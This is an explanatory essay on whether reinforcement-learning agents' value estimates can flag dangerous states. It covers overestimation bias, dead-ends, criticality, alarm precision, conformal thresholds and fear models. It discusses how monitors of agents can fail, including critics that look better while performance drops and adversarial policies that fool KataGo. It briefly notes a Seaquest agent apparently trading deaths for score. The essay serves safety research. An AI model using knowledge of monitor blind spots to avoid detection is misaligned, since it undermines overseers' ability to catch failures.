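# Can an agent's own value estimates flag dangerous states?

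## Value estimates, danger, and what a warning must do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the consequences of its own actions. Engineers have applied it to board games, robots and communication networks, and since about 2022 to training language models. Many of these agents also learn to predict how much reward they will receive in the future. This prediction, called the value estimate, is used to improve the agent's behaviour, but it might also help detect danger. A low estimate or a sudden drop might mean that something is about to go wrong, and could prompt a human overseer to step in or trigger an automatic brake.

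The Go program AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, had a value estimate, produced by a network that predicted its chance of winning. In March 2016 it lost one game of five to the champion Lee Sedol. According to NPR's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis, who led the team, wrote afterwards that the estimate was around 70% when the program made its mistake on move 79 and then "dived on move 87". The estimate did reflect the mistake, but only eight moves later.

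### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation such as the positions of a robot and the objects around it. It picks an action by means of its policy, a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that the designers define so that higher totals mean better performance. The agent's aim is a large return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

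return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions of value. V(s) is the average return of an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. Both depend on the policy, so an icy road has a higher value for a careful driver than for a reckless one. Exact values average over every possible future, so they can be computed only in small problems. In larger ones, a neural network called the critic learns to approximate them. Its output is the value estimate, which can be wrong.

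Learning is possible because each value has a fixed relation to the next one, which the Bellman equation expresses:

V(s) = average of [ r + γ·V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the average is over the policy's choice of action and the environment's randomness. For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions, because the value of a state is then the value of its best action.

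Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. Leaving by the lower exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at 0. On the first run, the agent leaves the third square through the lower exit, and its estimate for that move becomes 1. On the second run, its estimate for moving from the second square to the third becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third run, its estimate for moving from the first square to the second becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each such calculation is called a backup, and in this corridor the reward's effect on the estimates reaches one square further back with each run.

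In larger problems, the algorithm usually moves an estimate only part of the way towards the target r + γ·V(s′). This target contains an estimate itself, and training on it is called bootstrapping. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until the run ends and adds up the rewards the agent received. Its targets are noisy but contain no earlier estimates. Bootstrapping is often much more efficient, but an error in the estimate for one state enters the targets for the states before it. With a simple table of values, a bootstrapped method such as Q-learning still converges on the right answer, as Murphy notes, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A robot cannot meet this condition in practice, because it would have to keep repeating actions that make it crash. With neural networks, convergence is not guaranteed even if the condition is met.

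The discount factor γ also limits how far ahead a value can warn of danger. A penalty of 100 that is fifty steps away lowers the current value by about half a point if γ is 0.9 (100 × 0.9⁵⁰), but by about 60 if γ is 0.99. A designer who picks γ to make training smooth therefore also determines how early any alarm based on the value can go off.

### Four things that danger can mean

People who call a state dangerous may mean that the agent can expect a poor return from it, that a catastrophe is likely, that failure is already unavoidable, or that a wrong move now would have severe consequences. A state can easily be dangerous in one of these senses but not another. The table gives numbers for an imaginary delivery robot that earns 20 for a delivery and loses 100 for falling down a stairwell, with no discounting.

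| Situation | Value | Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | Chance of a fall | Best action minus worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, nothing left to deliver | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Wet floor by the stairwell, every route equally slippery | 14 | −100 | 5% | 0 |
| Already tipping over the top step | −100 | −100 | 100% | 0 |
| At the edge with a sure grip, one wrong step from a fall | 20 | 20 | 0% | 120 |

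An alarm triggered by low value estimates would flag the robot as it tips over, followed by the state with the next-lowest value, the parked robot, which is in no danger.

The same confusion occurs with real agents. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) tracks the value estimate of Crafty, a game-playing agent that earns rewards for one-off achievements. By step 300 Crafty had collected nearly everything except a diamond, and its value estimate was very low until it found the diamond at step 610. The estimate then fell to about zero because few rewards remained, so a low value here meant that Crafty had almost finished.

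A state's average return can be good even when the chance of catastrophe is high. On the wet floor the robot delivers 95 times in 100, so its average return is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, which is respectable. The risk is visible in the lower tail of the return distribution, usually summarized by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses CVaR this way and reports identifying hopeless states earlier. An agent can also predict harm directly with a separate estimate, called a safety critic. In an early version, Geibel and colleagues (2005) defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, such as a collision. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that the agent had to visit error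 states repeatedly to learn that probability.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does next. The paper studies patients with sepsis in intensive care, using a value function whose only reward is −1 on a transition to the bad outcome, with no discount. With the sign reversed, the best achievable value is the probability of the bad outcome if every later treatment is the right one. The patient is in a dead-end exactly when this probability is 1 for every available treatment. A patient who is likely to die under current care may not be in a dead-end, because another treatment might still help. For a warning, the states just before a dead-end matter most, because they offer the last chance to act.

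Detecting moments when a wrong action would do a lot of harm requires another signal. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) calls a state critical if acting at random there is much worse than acting optimally, and estimates this from the learned Q values. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) made the idea measurable by defining "true criticality" as the expected loss of discounted reward if random actions replace the agent's own for the next n steps. In the video game Pong, it is near zero while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Measuring it takes many simulated continuations from the same moment, which is too slow for live use, so the paper pairs it with a quick proxy, such as the gap between the best and the worst action. The proxy errs in both directions, so the paper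 also measures how it relates to true criticality and derives safety margins from that relation. For one agent in the Atari game Beamrider, the lowest 5% of margins contained 47% of the agent's losses, about nine times the share that a random 5% would contain.

The gap between action values no longer flags danger once the agent has reached a dead-end. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) notes that when a collision is imminent in a driving scenario, all actions may have similar values because none of them changes the outcome. A large gap therefore marks the time to intervene, and once that time has passed, the gap is small again, as it is on an empty road.

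### Harms that the reward leaves out

Every signal in the table except the chance of a fall comes from the reward, and a value estimate can reflect only harms that the reward penalises. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They stress that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

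Suppose that in Murphy's corridor the vase stands between the third square and the exit, and the robot breaks it on its way out. As the robot approaches the vase, its value estimate rises from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1. These estimates match the reward exactly, and they rise right up to the accident. Now suppose the designer subtracts 2 from the reward for breaking the vase. The last step is then worth 1 − 2 = −1. If the robot keeps to the same route, the same backups give −0.81, −0.9 and −1, so the value now falls as the robot approaches the vase.

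A small penalty causes a milder form of the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a reward for drones that relay wireless signals, calculated as a weighted sum of service quality minus penalties for energy use, collisions and broken rules. If the safety penalties are weak, the drones may learn to break the rules, and a collision will then enter the value estimate as a routine deduction.

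Replacing the average with another statistic of the same returns does not help. If the reward has no term for breaking the vase, the worst 5% of returns look fine too, and careless actions are valued the same as careful ones or higher. A separate harm estimate helps only to the extent that someone has listed the harm and labelled examples of it.

### Ranking, calibration, lead time and precision

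Suppose the reward does cover the harm. A signal becomes an alarm once someone sets a threshold. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of dangerous cases that trigger the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of safe cases that do. A threshold that catches more dangerous cases usually flags more safe ones too. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it (AUC or AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. This number is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores as more alarming than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

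A critic can rank states well without being calibrated. It is calibrated if, among all the states where it estimates a 70% chance of success, about 70% end in success. Adding ten points to every estimate doesn't change the critic's AUC, but anyone who reads its output as a forecast will be too confident, and a threshold carried over from another agent will be wrong.

A monitor can also have a high AUC without firing early enough to serve as a warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that read language models' internal activations to detect when the models fall into endless repetition. These monitors are not value functions, but AUC has the same limitation for both. In one model, monitors at every layer reached an AUROC above 0.96, yet the best layer flagged seven times as much of the stretch just before the repetition began as the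 worst layer did. A rule based only on response length scored almost perfectly but could never warn, because it fired only when the failure had run its full course.

Lead time depends on which event marks its end. Maintenance engineers count from the first valid alarm to the breakdown, as *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) does. De Negri and colleagues count to the onset of the failure, which is stricter because an alarm during the failure does not count. For an agent that could still be rescued, the natural end point is the moment before the dead-end. Much evidence of good prediction comes from later than that. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five uncertainty measures on language-model agents with long tasks. None had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a task, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. The best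 reached 0.85, but only at completion.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) defines the value of a language-model agent's position as its probability of success when it resumes from there. It distinguishes failures in which this probability drops suddenly (cliffs) from those in which it declines gradually (erosion). Tasks with at most a one-in-eight chance of success at the outset count as doomed, with no later moment at which the agent lost them. A threshold on value has time to give a warning during erosion, but at a cliff it can detect the drop only after the bad action, unless the estimate anticipates that action.

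Then there is the rarity of danger. Take an agent that is in danger in 1 step of 1,000, and an alarm that catches 90% of dangerous steps and goes off falsely on 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 steps there are 100 dangerous ones, of which the alarm catches 90. The 99,900 safe steps produce 4,995 false alarms. Of 5,085 alarms in all, 90 are real, or 1.8%. The general formula for this share, the precision, appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). With p for the base rate of danger, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, it is

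precision = p·TPR / [ p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR ]

In this example, the false positive rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. At the 5% rate, if false alarms occurred independently at each step, more than 99% of safe 100-step runs would contain at least one.

Published precision figures can mislead because precision depends on how common failures are in the test data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a failure detector but cautions against relying on that figure, because 144 of the 165 test runs were failures. At realistic failure rates, most of the detector's flags would be false. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting violence, estimates that an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a precision of roughly 70% when half of all cases are positive, 25% when 10% are, and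 10% when 3% are.

Researchers disagree about whether ROC curves are misleading when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that they make classifiers look deceptively good. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, responded with simulations in which positives made up 50%, 10% or 1% of the data. A given classifier's AUC stayed the same, while the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically. Richardson and colleagues are right that rarity does not inflate the AUC, which makes it a sound way to compare two signals. But whoever responds to the alarms needs to know the precision, the fraction of alarms that are correct, and the AUC does not determine that without the base rate.

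### Uncertainty, and thresholds with a guarantee

A value estimate can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. If a robot slips on ice one time in ten, more practice will help it estimate that rate but will not tell it whether it will slip on the next step. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the robot has never entered a certain corridor, a few visits would remove much of this uncertainty. The spread of the return distribution reflects aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers commonly train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how much their estimates disagree. Disagreement does not match any of the four meanings of danger, since an unfamiliar corridor may be safe. It can indicate that the value estimate there deserves little trust,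 whether it is high or low.

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold with a bounded error rate. Its split form, described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), uses one part of the data to build a score and a held-out part to see how large the scores typically are. For an alarm on low value, one can take N held-out runs that ended badly, record the lowest value each reached before the failure, and set the threshold at the highest of these. The alarm misses a new bad run only if that run's lowest value exceeds all N. If the new run is of the same kind as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 runs, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/(N + 1). *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied such thresholds to a driver warning system and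 to robotic grasping. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) fitted a warning system for a quadcopter to 25 unsafe flights, so the smallest miss rate it could enforce was 1/26, or just under 4%.

The guarantee holds even for a worthless score, because the threshold is then set so that the alarm sounds nearly all the time. It is also an average over possible sets of held-out runs, so an unlucky set may give poor coverage, as *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) emphasises. Its main limitation is that it assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping old and new runs would not change the statistics. That assumption fails if the agent has since changed its policy or moved to a new building.

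### Two rival expectations

One view is that value estimates should work as alarms with little modification. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate a robot's progress, builds this view into its scoring. The value should fall when an error begins and should not rise overall while the error continues. The benchmark takes the peak before the largest decline as the estimated start of the failure. If critics generally behave like this, an overseer needs little more than a good threshold on the value or on how fast it falls.

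The rival view is that value estimates are least accurate in dangerous states. A competent agent seldom visits disasters, so its critic has few examples of them. Training that takes the highest of several noisy estimates pushes the errors upwards, so a poorly known state tends to look better than it is. Fatemi and colleagues note that this overestimation reduces false alarms and increases missed alarms.

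In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), an opponent trained to exploit the strong Go program KataGo lured it into forming a group of stones that loops back on itself, a shape that is normally very rare. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning had passed 90% before move 10. It could have saved the group and the game until move 189, but it did not. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a subtler failure in robot models that predict the results of actions. It calls a model failure-insensitive when its predictions do not distinguish between actions that succeed and actions that fail from the same starting point. Such a model need not be optimistic. It may give both kinds of action a low value, and lowering all its values further would not produce a warning.

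The two views differ on the size and direction of the error in the value estimates in the steps before a failure, which can be measured. Under the first view, these estimates are close to the returns that follow, and the alarm leaves more than enough time to act. Under the second, the estimates are too high, or don't differ between trajectories that lead to failure and safe ones, until it is too late to act. Each view may be correct for different failures, depending on how often the agent encountered them in training.

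## Why taking the maximum makes value estimates too high

The suspicion that value estimates are too high in dangerous states begins with the training target. In Q-learning, this target contains the highest of the estimates for the next state:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to have a positive error. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this effect as a main cause of the failures researchers had when combining Q-learning with neural networks.

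Taking the maximum can make value estimates too high even when each estimate is right on average. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the best action, so its average is at least that action's true value. The average is strictly higher if another action's estimate sometimes exceeds the best action's estimate.

To find the size of the bias, Thrun and Schwartz assumed that all n actions have the same true value and that their errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Take four actions with true value 0 and errors between −1 and 1. The maximum is below x only if all four errors are, which has probability ((1 + x)/2)⁴, and averaging over this distribution gives 0.6. There is also a quicker way to see it. Four random points cut an interval of length 2 into five gaps with an average length of 0.4, and the highest point lies one gap below the top, at 1 −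 0.4 = 0.6. In general,

expected maximum = true value + ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

Taking the maximum makes the estimated value of a state too high on average, even when the estimate for each action is unbiased. With errors of up to 1, this bias is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

The maximum can be too high even when the errors are not independent or random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered a state with m equally good actions whose errors add up to exactly zero. If the average squared error is C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For four actions and C = 0.3, it is too high by at least about 0.32.

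The bias is largest when all actions are equally good. It vanishes when the best action is so far ahead that its range of error does not overlap with that of the next best. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many moves lead to similar places, and a small one in games with few good moves. Suppose the delivery robot is at the edge of the stairwell and only one action is safe. That action is ahead by 120 points, so taking the maximum adds no bias unless the errors are very large. Once the robot is tipping over, every action is worth −100 and the bias is largest. Taking the maximum therefore inflates the estimated values of hopeless states more than those of states where one action can still save the agent. But errors of 1 are trivial next to −100, so the bias could prevent an alarm only if the critic's errors in hopeless states are large.

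### How bootstrapping carries the error backwards

The inflated maximum becomes part of the target for the state before. With four tied actions, errors of up to 1 and a discount of 0.99, one backup adds 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The next backup passes on 99% of that and adds another 0.594, which makes 1.18. After ten backups the bias is about 5.7, after a hundred about 38, and it approaches a limit of

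0.6 · (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 0.6 × 0.99/0.01 = 59.4

Every true value in this problem is 0. At a discount of 0.9, the limit is only 5.4. A discount close to 1 lets an alarm react to distant penalties, but it also lets more of this bias build up.

The limit of 59.4 is a worst case that requires new errors at every backup, ties in every state and nothing to correct the estimates. Real rewards usually bring the estimates back down, but Thrun and Schwartz still saw large errors with a simulated robot that received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

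Much smaller errors can also cause problems, because the true values of neighbouring states differ so little. The value should rise slightly with each step toward a distant goal, and a small bias can cancel or reverse that rise. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, for a 60-step path with five actions per state and a goal worth 1, Q-learning should be expected to fail unless the errors stay below about 0.0094. An alarm that reacts to falling values relies on the same small differences.

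### Even and uneven errors

A uniform error doesn't change the ranking of states. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) write in *ADDQ* that the same is true of actions, where a global shift doesn't change which one the agent prefers and only local differences in overestimation mislead it. *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) gives an example of a nearly uniform error. In an inventory problem where random behaviour covered the whole state space, the learned values had roughly the right shape but were about 0.1 too high throughout.

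When errors are larger in some states than in others, taking the maximum can make a worse state look better. Suppose that an agent knows one state well. Its four actions are all worth 0 and the errors are at most 0.1, so the maximum averages 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. In a little-known state, all four actions are worth −0.3 and the errors go up to 1, so the maximum averages −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3. If the errors are independent, the worse state gets the higher estimate in nearly four cases out of five, and it would still do so more often than not if its true value were somewhat lower. In those cases, no threshold on the value can flag the worse state without also flagging the better one, and subtracting a constant from both estimates does not help.

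How uneven the errors are depends on chance and experience. Döring and colleagues derived a lower bound on the bias for a simple problem in which the agent first goes left or right and then picks one of k actions with normally distributed rewards. The bound is proportional to

σ · √(log k) / √N

where σ is the spread of the rewards and N the number of times the agent has tried each action. With a hundredth of the experience, the minimum bias is ten times as large. If the rewards on the right are worse on average but much noisier, Q-learning can come to prefer the right. Aleatoric uncertainty enters through σ and epistemic uncertainty through N, so a state that is both risky and rarely visited is overrated for two reasons.

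Roulette shows how large the overestimates can be. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulated a player who could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, each losing about 5 cents on average, or walk away without winning or losing anything. With a discount factor of 0.95, and after 100,000 rounds in which it updated every action, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. When the learning rate declined more slowly, the figure was still about $9.60. Q-learning ranked walking away last, although it was the only safe action, because its outcome was certain and its estimate had no error to inflate.

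### Measurements in games and simulated robots

Until 2015, researchers did not know how common such overestimates were in large problems. Van Hasselt and colleagues then tested DQN (deep Q-network), which combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned Atari games from the screen. They compared its average value estimate with the discounted return the trained agent went on to collect. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, though by very different amounts. The games were deterministic, so randomness in the environment did not cause the overestimates.

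In Pong, DQN overestimated values only slightly and played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its value estimates rose sharply during training while its scores fell. Anyone monitoring those two agents by their average value estimate would have thought they were improving.

A robot's actions, such as the forces at each joint, vary continuously, so a program cannot list them all and take the highest value. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy network to output actions that the critic, the network that estimates value, scores highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that the bias can arise even without an explicit maximum. A small policy update based on the critic's estimates raises the estimated value at least as much as an update based on the true values would, and raises the true value at most as much.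 If the estimates were not too low before the update, they are too high on average after it.

Fujimoto and colleagues then measured the effect in DDPG, a widely used method of this kind, on two simulated walking robots. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average return of 1,000 runs that started from states in the agent's stored experience. The critic's estimates were clearly too high on both robots. Fujimoto and colleagues also described a feedback loop in which the critic overestimates the value of a poor action, the policy shifts towards that action, and the next updates reinforce the choice.

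### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

Taking the maximum uses the same estimates to choose an action and to assign its value. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. To update one set, the algorithm picks the best next action according to that set but takes the action's value from the other. If an action is picked because one set overestimates it, there is no reason to expect the other set to overestimate it too.

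Fujimoto and colleagues went further with clipped double Q-learning, part of their TD3 algorithm. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates for the chosen action. The table compares these methods on the example above, with four tied actions and independent errors.

| Method | Familiar state, true value 0 | Little-known state, true value −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of one set | 0.06 | 0.30 |
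| Choose with one set, score with another | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Lower of the two scores | −0.01 | −0.37 |
| Choose with one set, score with an identical copy | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Both repairs restore the correct ranking, and clipping also widens the gap. Fujimoto and colleagues noted this side effect, which arises because the expected minimum falls as the errors grow, so clipping favours states with reliable estimates. Neither repair has any effect if the two sets of estimates have the same errors, as the last row shows.

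DQN has a second network, a copy of the main one that the program updates only every few thousand steps to keep the targets stable. Double DQN, by van Hasselt and colleagues, chooses the action with the main network and scores it with this older copy. Its estimates were much closer to the true returns than DQN's, and the median score over 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's. In actor-critic methods, however, Fujimoto and colleagues found that this separation made little difference, because the policy changes so slowly that the two networks are nearly the same.

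Later measurements show that much of the bias remained in Atari games too. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, reran Double DQN on 57 games and found overestimation in every one except Montezuma's Revenge. They then trained two sets of estimates that shared most of one network, each on targets from the other. This reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games but did not remove it. Two fully separate networks reduced it much further, often so far that they underestimated values, but played somewhat worse than the shared version.

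Van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning underestimates the highest action value whenever its first set of estimates sometimes picks an inferior action. Suppose that two actions are worth 0 and −0.5, with errors of up to 1 in their estimates. The worse action looks better 28% of the time, so the double estimate averages −0.14 rather than 0. An agent that acted on the first set of estimates would also average −0.14. This is arguably the right number for an alarm, since it reflects the risk that the agent will choose badly.

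The number of actions also affects whether value estimates are too high or too low. In tests with large action sets, *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) found that Double Q-learning and one ensemble method underestimated values, while the other existing methods overestimated them.

Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread the error. That argument is sound for learning, but underestimation causes problems when the estimates are used as an alarm. An underestimated safe state causes false alarms, which can easily outnumber real ones when danger is rare. Its estimate can also stay too low, since the agent has little reason to visit the state and correct it. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025)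 lists both underestimation and insufficient exploration as known effects of clipping.

An accurate score does not guarantee a good choice either. *CARE-VI* (2026) tested a problem with a single best action and critics that overrated particular regions of the action space. When the same critic chose and scored the actions, the scores had a lasting positive bias. Scoring with a separately generated evaluator kept the bias near zero, but the chosen actions were still about as far from the best one. They improved only when the selection also accounted for disagreement between estimates. A separate evaluator might therefore work as a monitor even when it does little to improve the agent's behaviour.

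### Where the error concentrates

Van Hasselt, Fujimoto, Nagarajan and their colleagues all averaged their measurements over states that the agent visited. A rare state just before a failure barely affects such an average. A critic could have an average error near zero and still be far too optimistic in one state out of a thousand, which might be the one that an alarm needs to detect.

*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives limits on overestimation from the critic's uncertainty about each state and action, consistent with the dependence on σ and N that Döring and colleagues found. This predicts more overestimation where outcomes are noisy or data are scarce. Dangerous states often have these features, but many harmless states do too.

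A more direct link to failure comes from Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, although the cause there is not the maximum. They studied contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a critic to recognise which goals the agent will reach from a given state and action. The training examples are places that the agent reached later in the same run. If a robot falls, the run ends and there are no further examples. The standard method then rescales the remaining ones to a total weight of 1, so a run that ends in a fall after ten steps counts as much as one that goes on for a thousand. For a run with L steps left before failure, this inflates the value by a factor of

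1 / (1 − γᴸ)

At the discount of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used, the factor is about 1.0 with 1,000 steps left, 1.6 with 100 and 10.5 with 10. So the estimate is most inflated shortly before the failure, when a warning would be most useful.

This is a derivation, and Li and colleagues did not measure the critic's error state by state, but their experiments suggest the bias has practical consequences. On twelve simulated navigation and movement tasks, agents trained with the standard method often reached the goal and then immediately fell or crashed. Agents trained with the missing weight restored survived longer and, in every task, spent at least as much time at the goal.

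### Correction by trial

One objection is that overestimates are temporary when an agent learns while it acts. The agent will prefer an overrated action, try it, get less reward than estimated and lower the estimate. Van Hasselt noted that this can reduce the bias, because agents that mostly take the highest-rated action try overrated actions more often than others. On this view, a well-trained agent's critic should be accurate in the states the agent actually visits.

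The roulette player shows one weakness of the reply. After each losing bet, the player was back at the same table, so the target included the inflated value of playing on. Experience corrected the estimate very slowly because most of the target was itself an estimate.

A fatal action does not have this problem, because the run ends and the target contains only the penalty. Suppose that the delivery robot wrongly values a step towards the stairwell at 20, that another route is worth 5, and that each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The robot takes the step, falls and receives a penalty of 100, which lowers the estimate from 20 to 8. Since 8 is still more than 5, the robot takes the step again. The second fall lowers the estimate to −2.8, and from then on the robot takes the other route. The error is corrected only after two falls, and an alarm based on this estimate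 would not have sounded before either of them.

If failure is random, the robot can take even longer to learn. On the wet floor, where it falls one time in twenty, the first 13 crossings are more likely than not to all go well. Each of these crossings is consistent with a value of 20, but the floor's true value is 14.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe the same problem in critics that predict cost. These critics underestimate the cost, which makes unsafe states look safe enough to explore. Developers can let an agent make its fatal mistakes in a simulator, as the Atari and walking agents did, but this corrects only the errors about hazards that the simulator reproduces. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try actions for itself, and Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) point out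 in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it therefore gets no new experience to correct the error.

Successful oversight can have the same effect. If a person or an automatic brake stops the robot every time it heads for the stairs, the robot never falls, and its estimate for that step stays at 20 unless someone records the intervention as a penalty.

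## Errors in states the agent rarely or never visits

An agent collects less data about failure as it gets better at avoiding it. Suppose a delivery robot falls down the stairs in an average of 1 out of 1,000 episodes (runs from start to finish). The chance of seeing no falls in 1,000 episodes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its developers would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, and about 100,000 to collect a hundred falls to train a danger estimate. If they then make the robot ten times safer, collecting another hundred falls will take about a million episodes.

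Falls also differ from one another. If the robot has ten equally common ways to fall, and each occurs in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 episodes will contain no example of a given kind. A danger estimate may therefore be trained on several falls, none of which resembles the next one.

Real agents can fail even less often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell roughly once in 110,000 episodes. A test as long as training would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failures, and most developers test for much less time than they train.

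Most of an agent's failures happen early in training, when it still performs poorly. They can improve a danger estimate only if the network retains what it learned from them and the trained agent still fails in similar ways.

### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

A table of values keeps each entry unchanged until the agent returns to that state. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on common states also shifts its estimates for rare ones. If the agent no longer visits dangerous states, no new data correct those shifts. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) showed that agents can repeat the same catastrophes for this reason, for as long as they keep learning.

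They studied DQN, the Atari-playing method, which learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. At first the agent fails often and lowers its value estimates for states near the danger. It then learns to stay away, and safe experience gradually replaces the failures in the buffer. The estimates drift until the dangerous action looks attractive again, and the agent fails once more. A larger penalty does not prevent this, because the penalty leaves the buffer with the failure. If a buffer holds a million steps and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, a robot that falls on average once in 1,000 episodes will have no fall in its buffer 37% of the time. Storing all experience only delays the problem, since failures become a shrinking share of the training data.

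Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. The player steps left or right on a hill that rises to the right. Standing higher earns more reward, but stepping past either edge is fatal. The best policy is to go right until some point and left beyond it. DQN soon learned to avoid the edges, but with further training it switched to always going right, and fell. The reward rises all the way to the right edge, so a network without recent examples of falls can easily extend the upward trend in value past the edge, where its estimate would need to drop to flag the danger.

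Their remedy was a separate network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from both. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep the states from all of them, so the fear model continues to train on old examples. DQN then learns from its usual target minus λ·F(s′), where F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty.

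In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, ordinary DQN settled into a constant failure rate, and agents with a fear model did far better. Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fear model reduced deaths and raised the score. In Freeway, ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned to play. In Seaquest, the score rose but the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest the agent may have found a strategy in which deaths were worth the extra points.

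The warning's usefulness depended on the fear radius. In Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius, and some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. The failing agents' fear models gave nonzero outputs only for the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to rebalance the pole. The surviving agents' models often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5 in states that were only mildly dangerous. Lipton and colleagues then set the radius to 20. A danger model trained only on the final moments before failures learns to recognise states where failure is already unavoidable, so its training labels need to start earlier.

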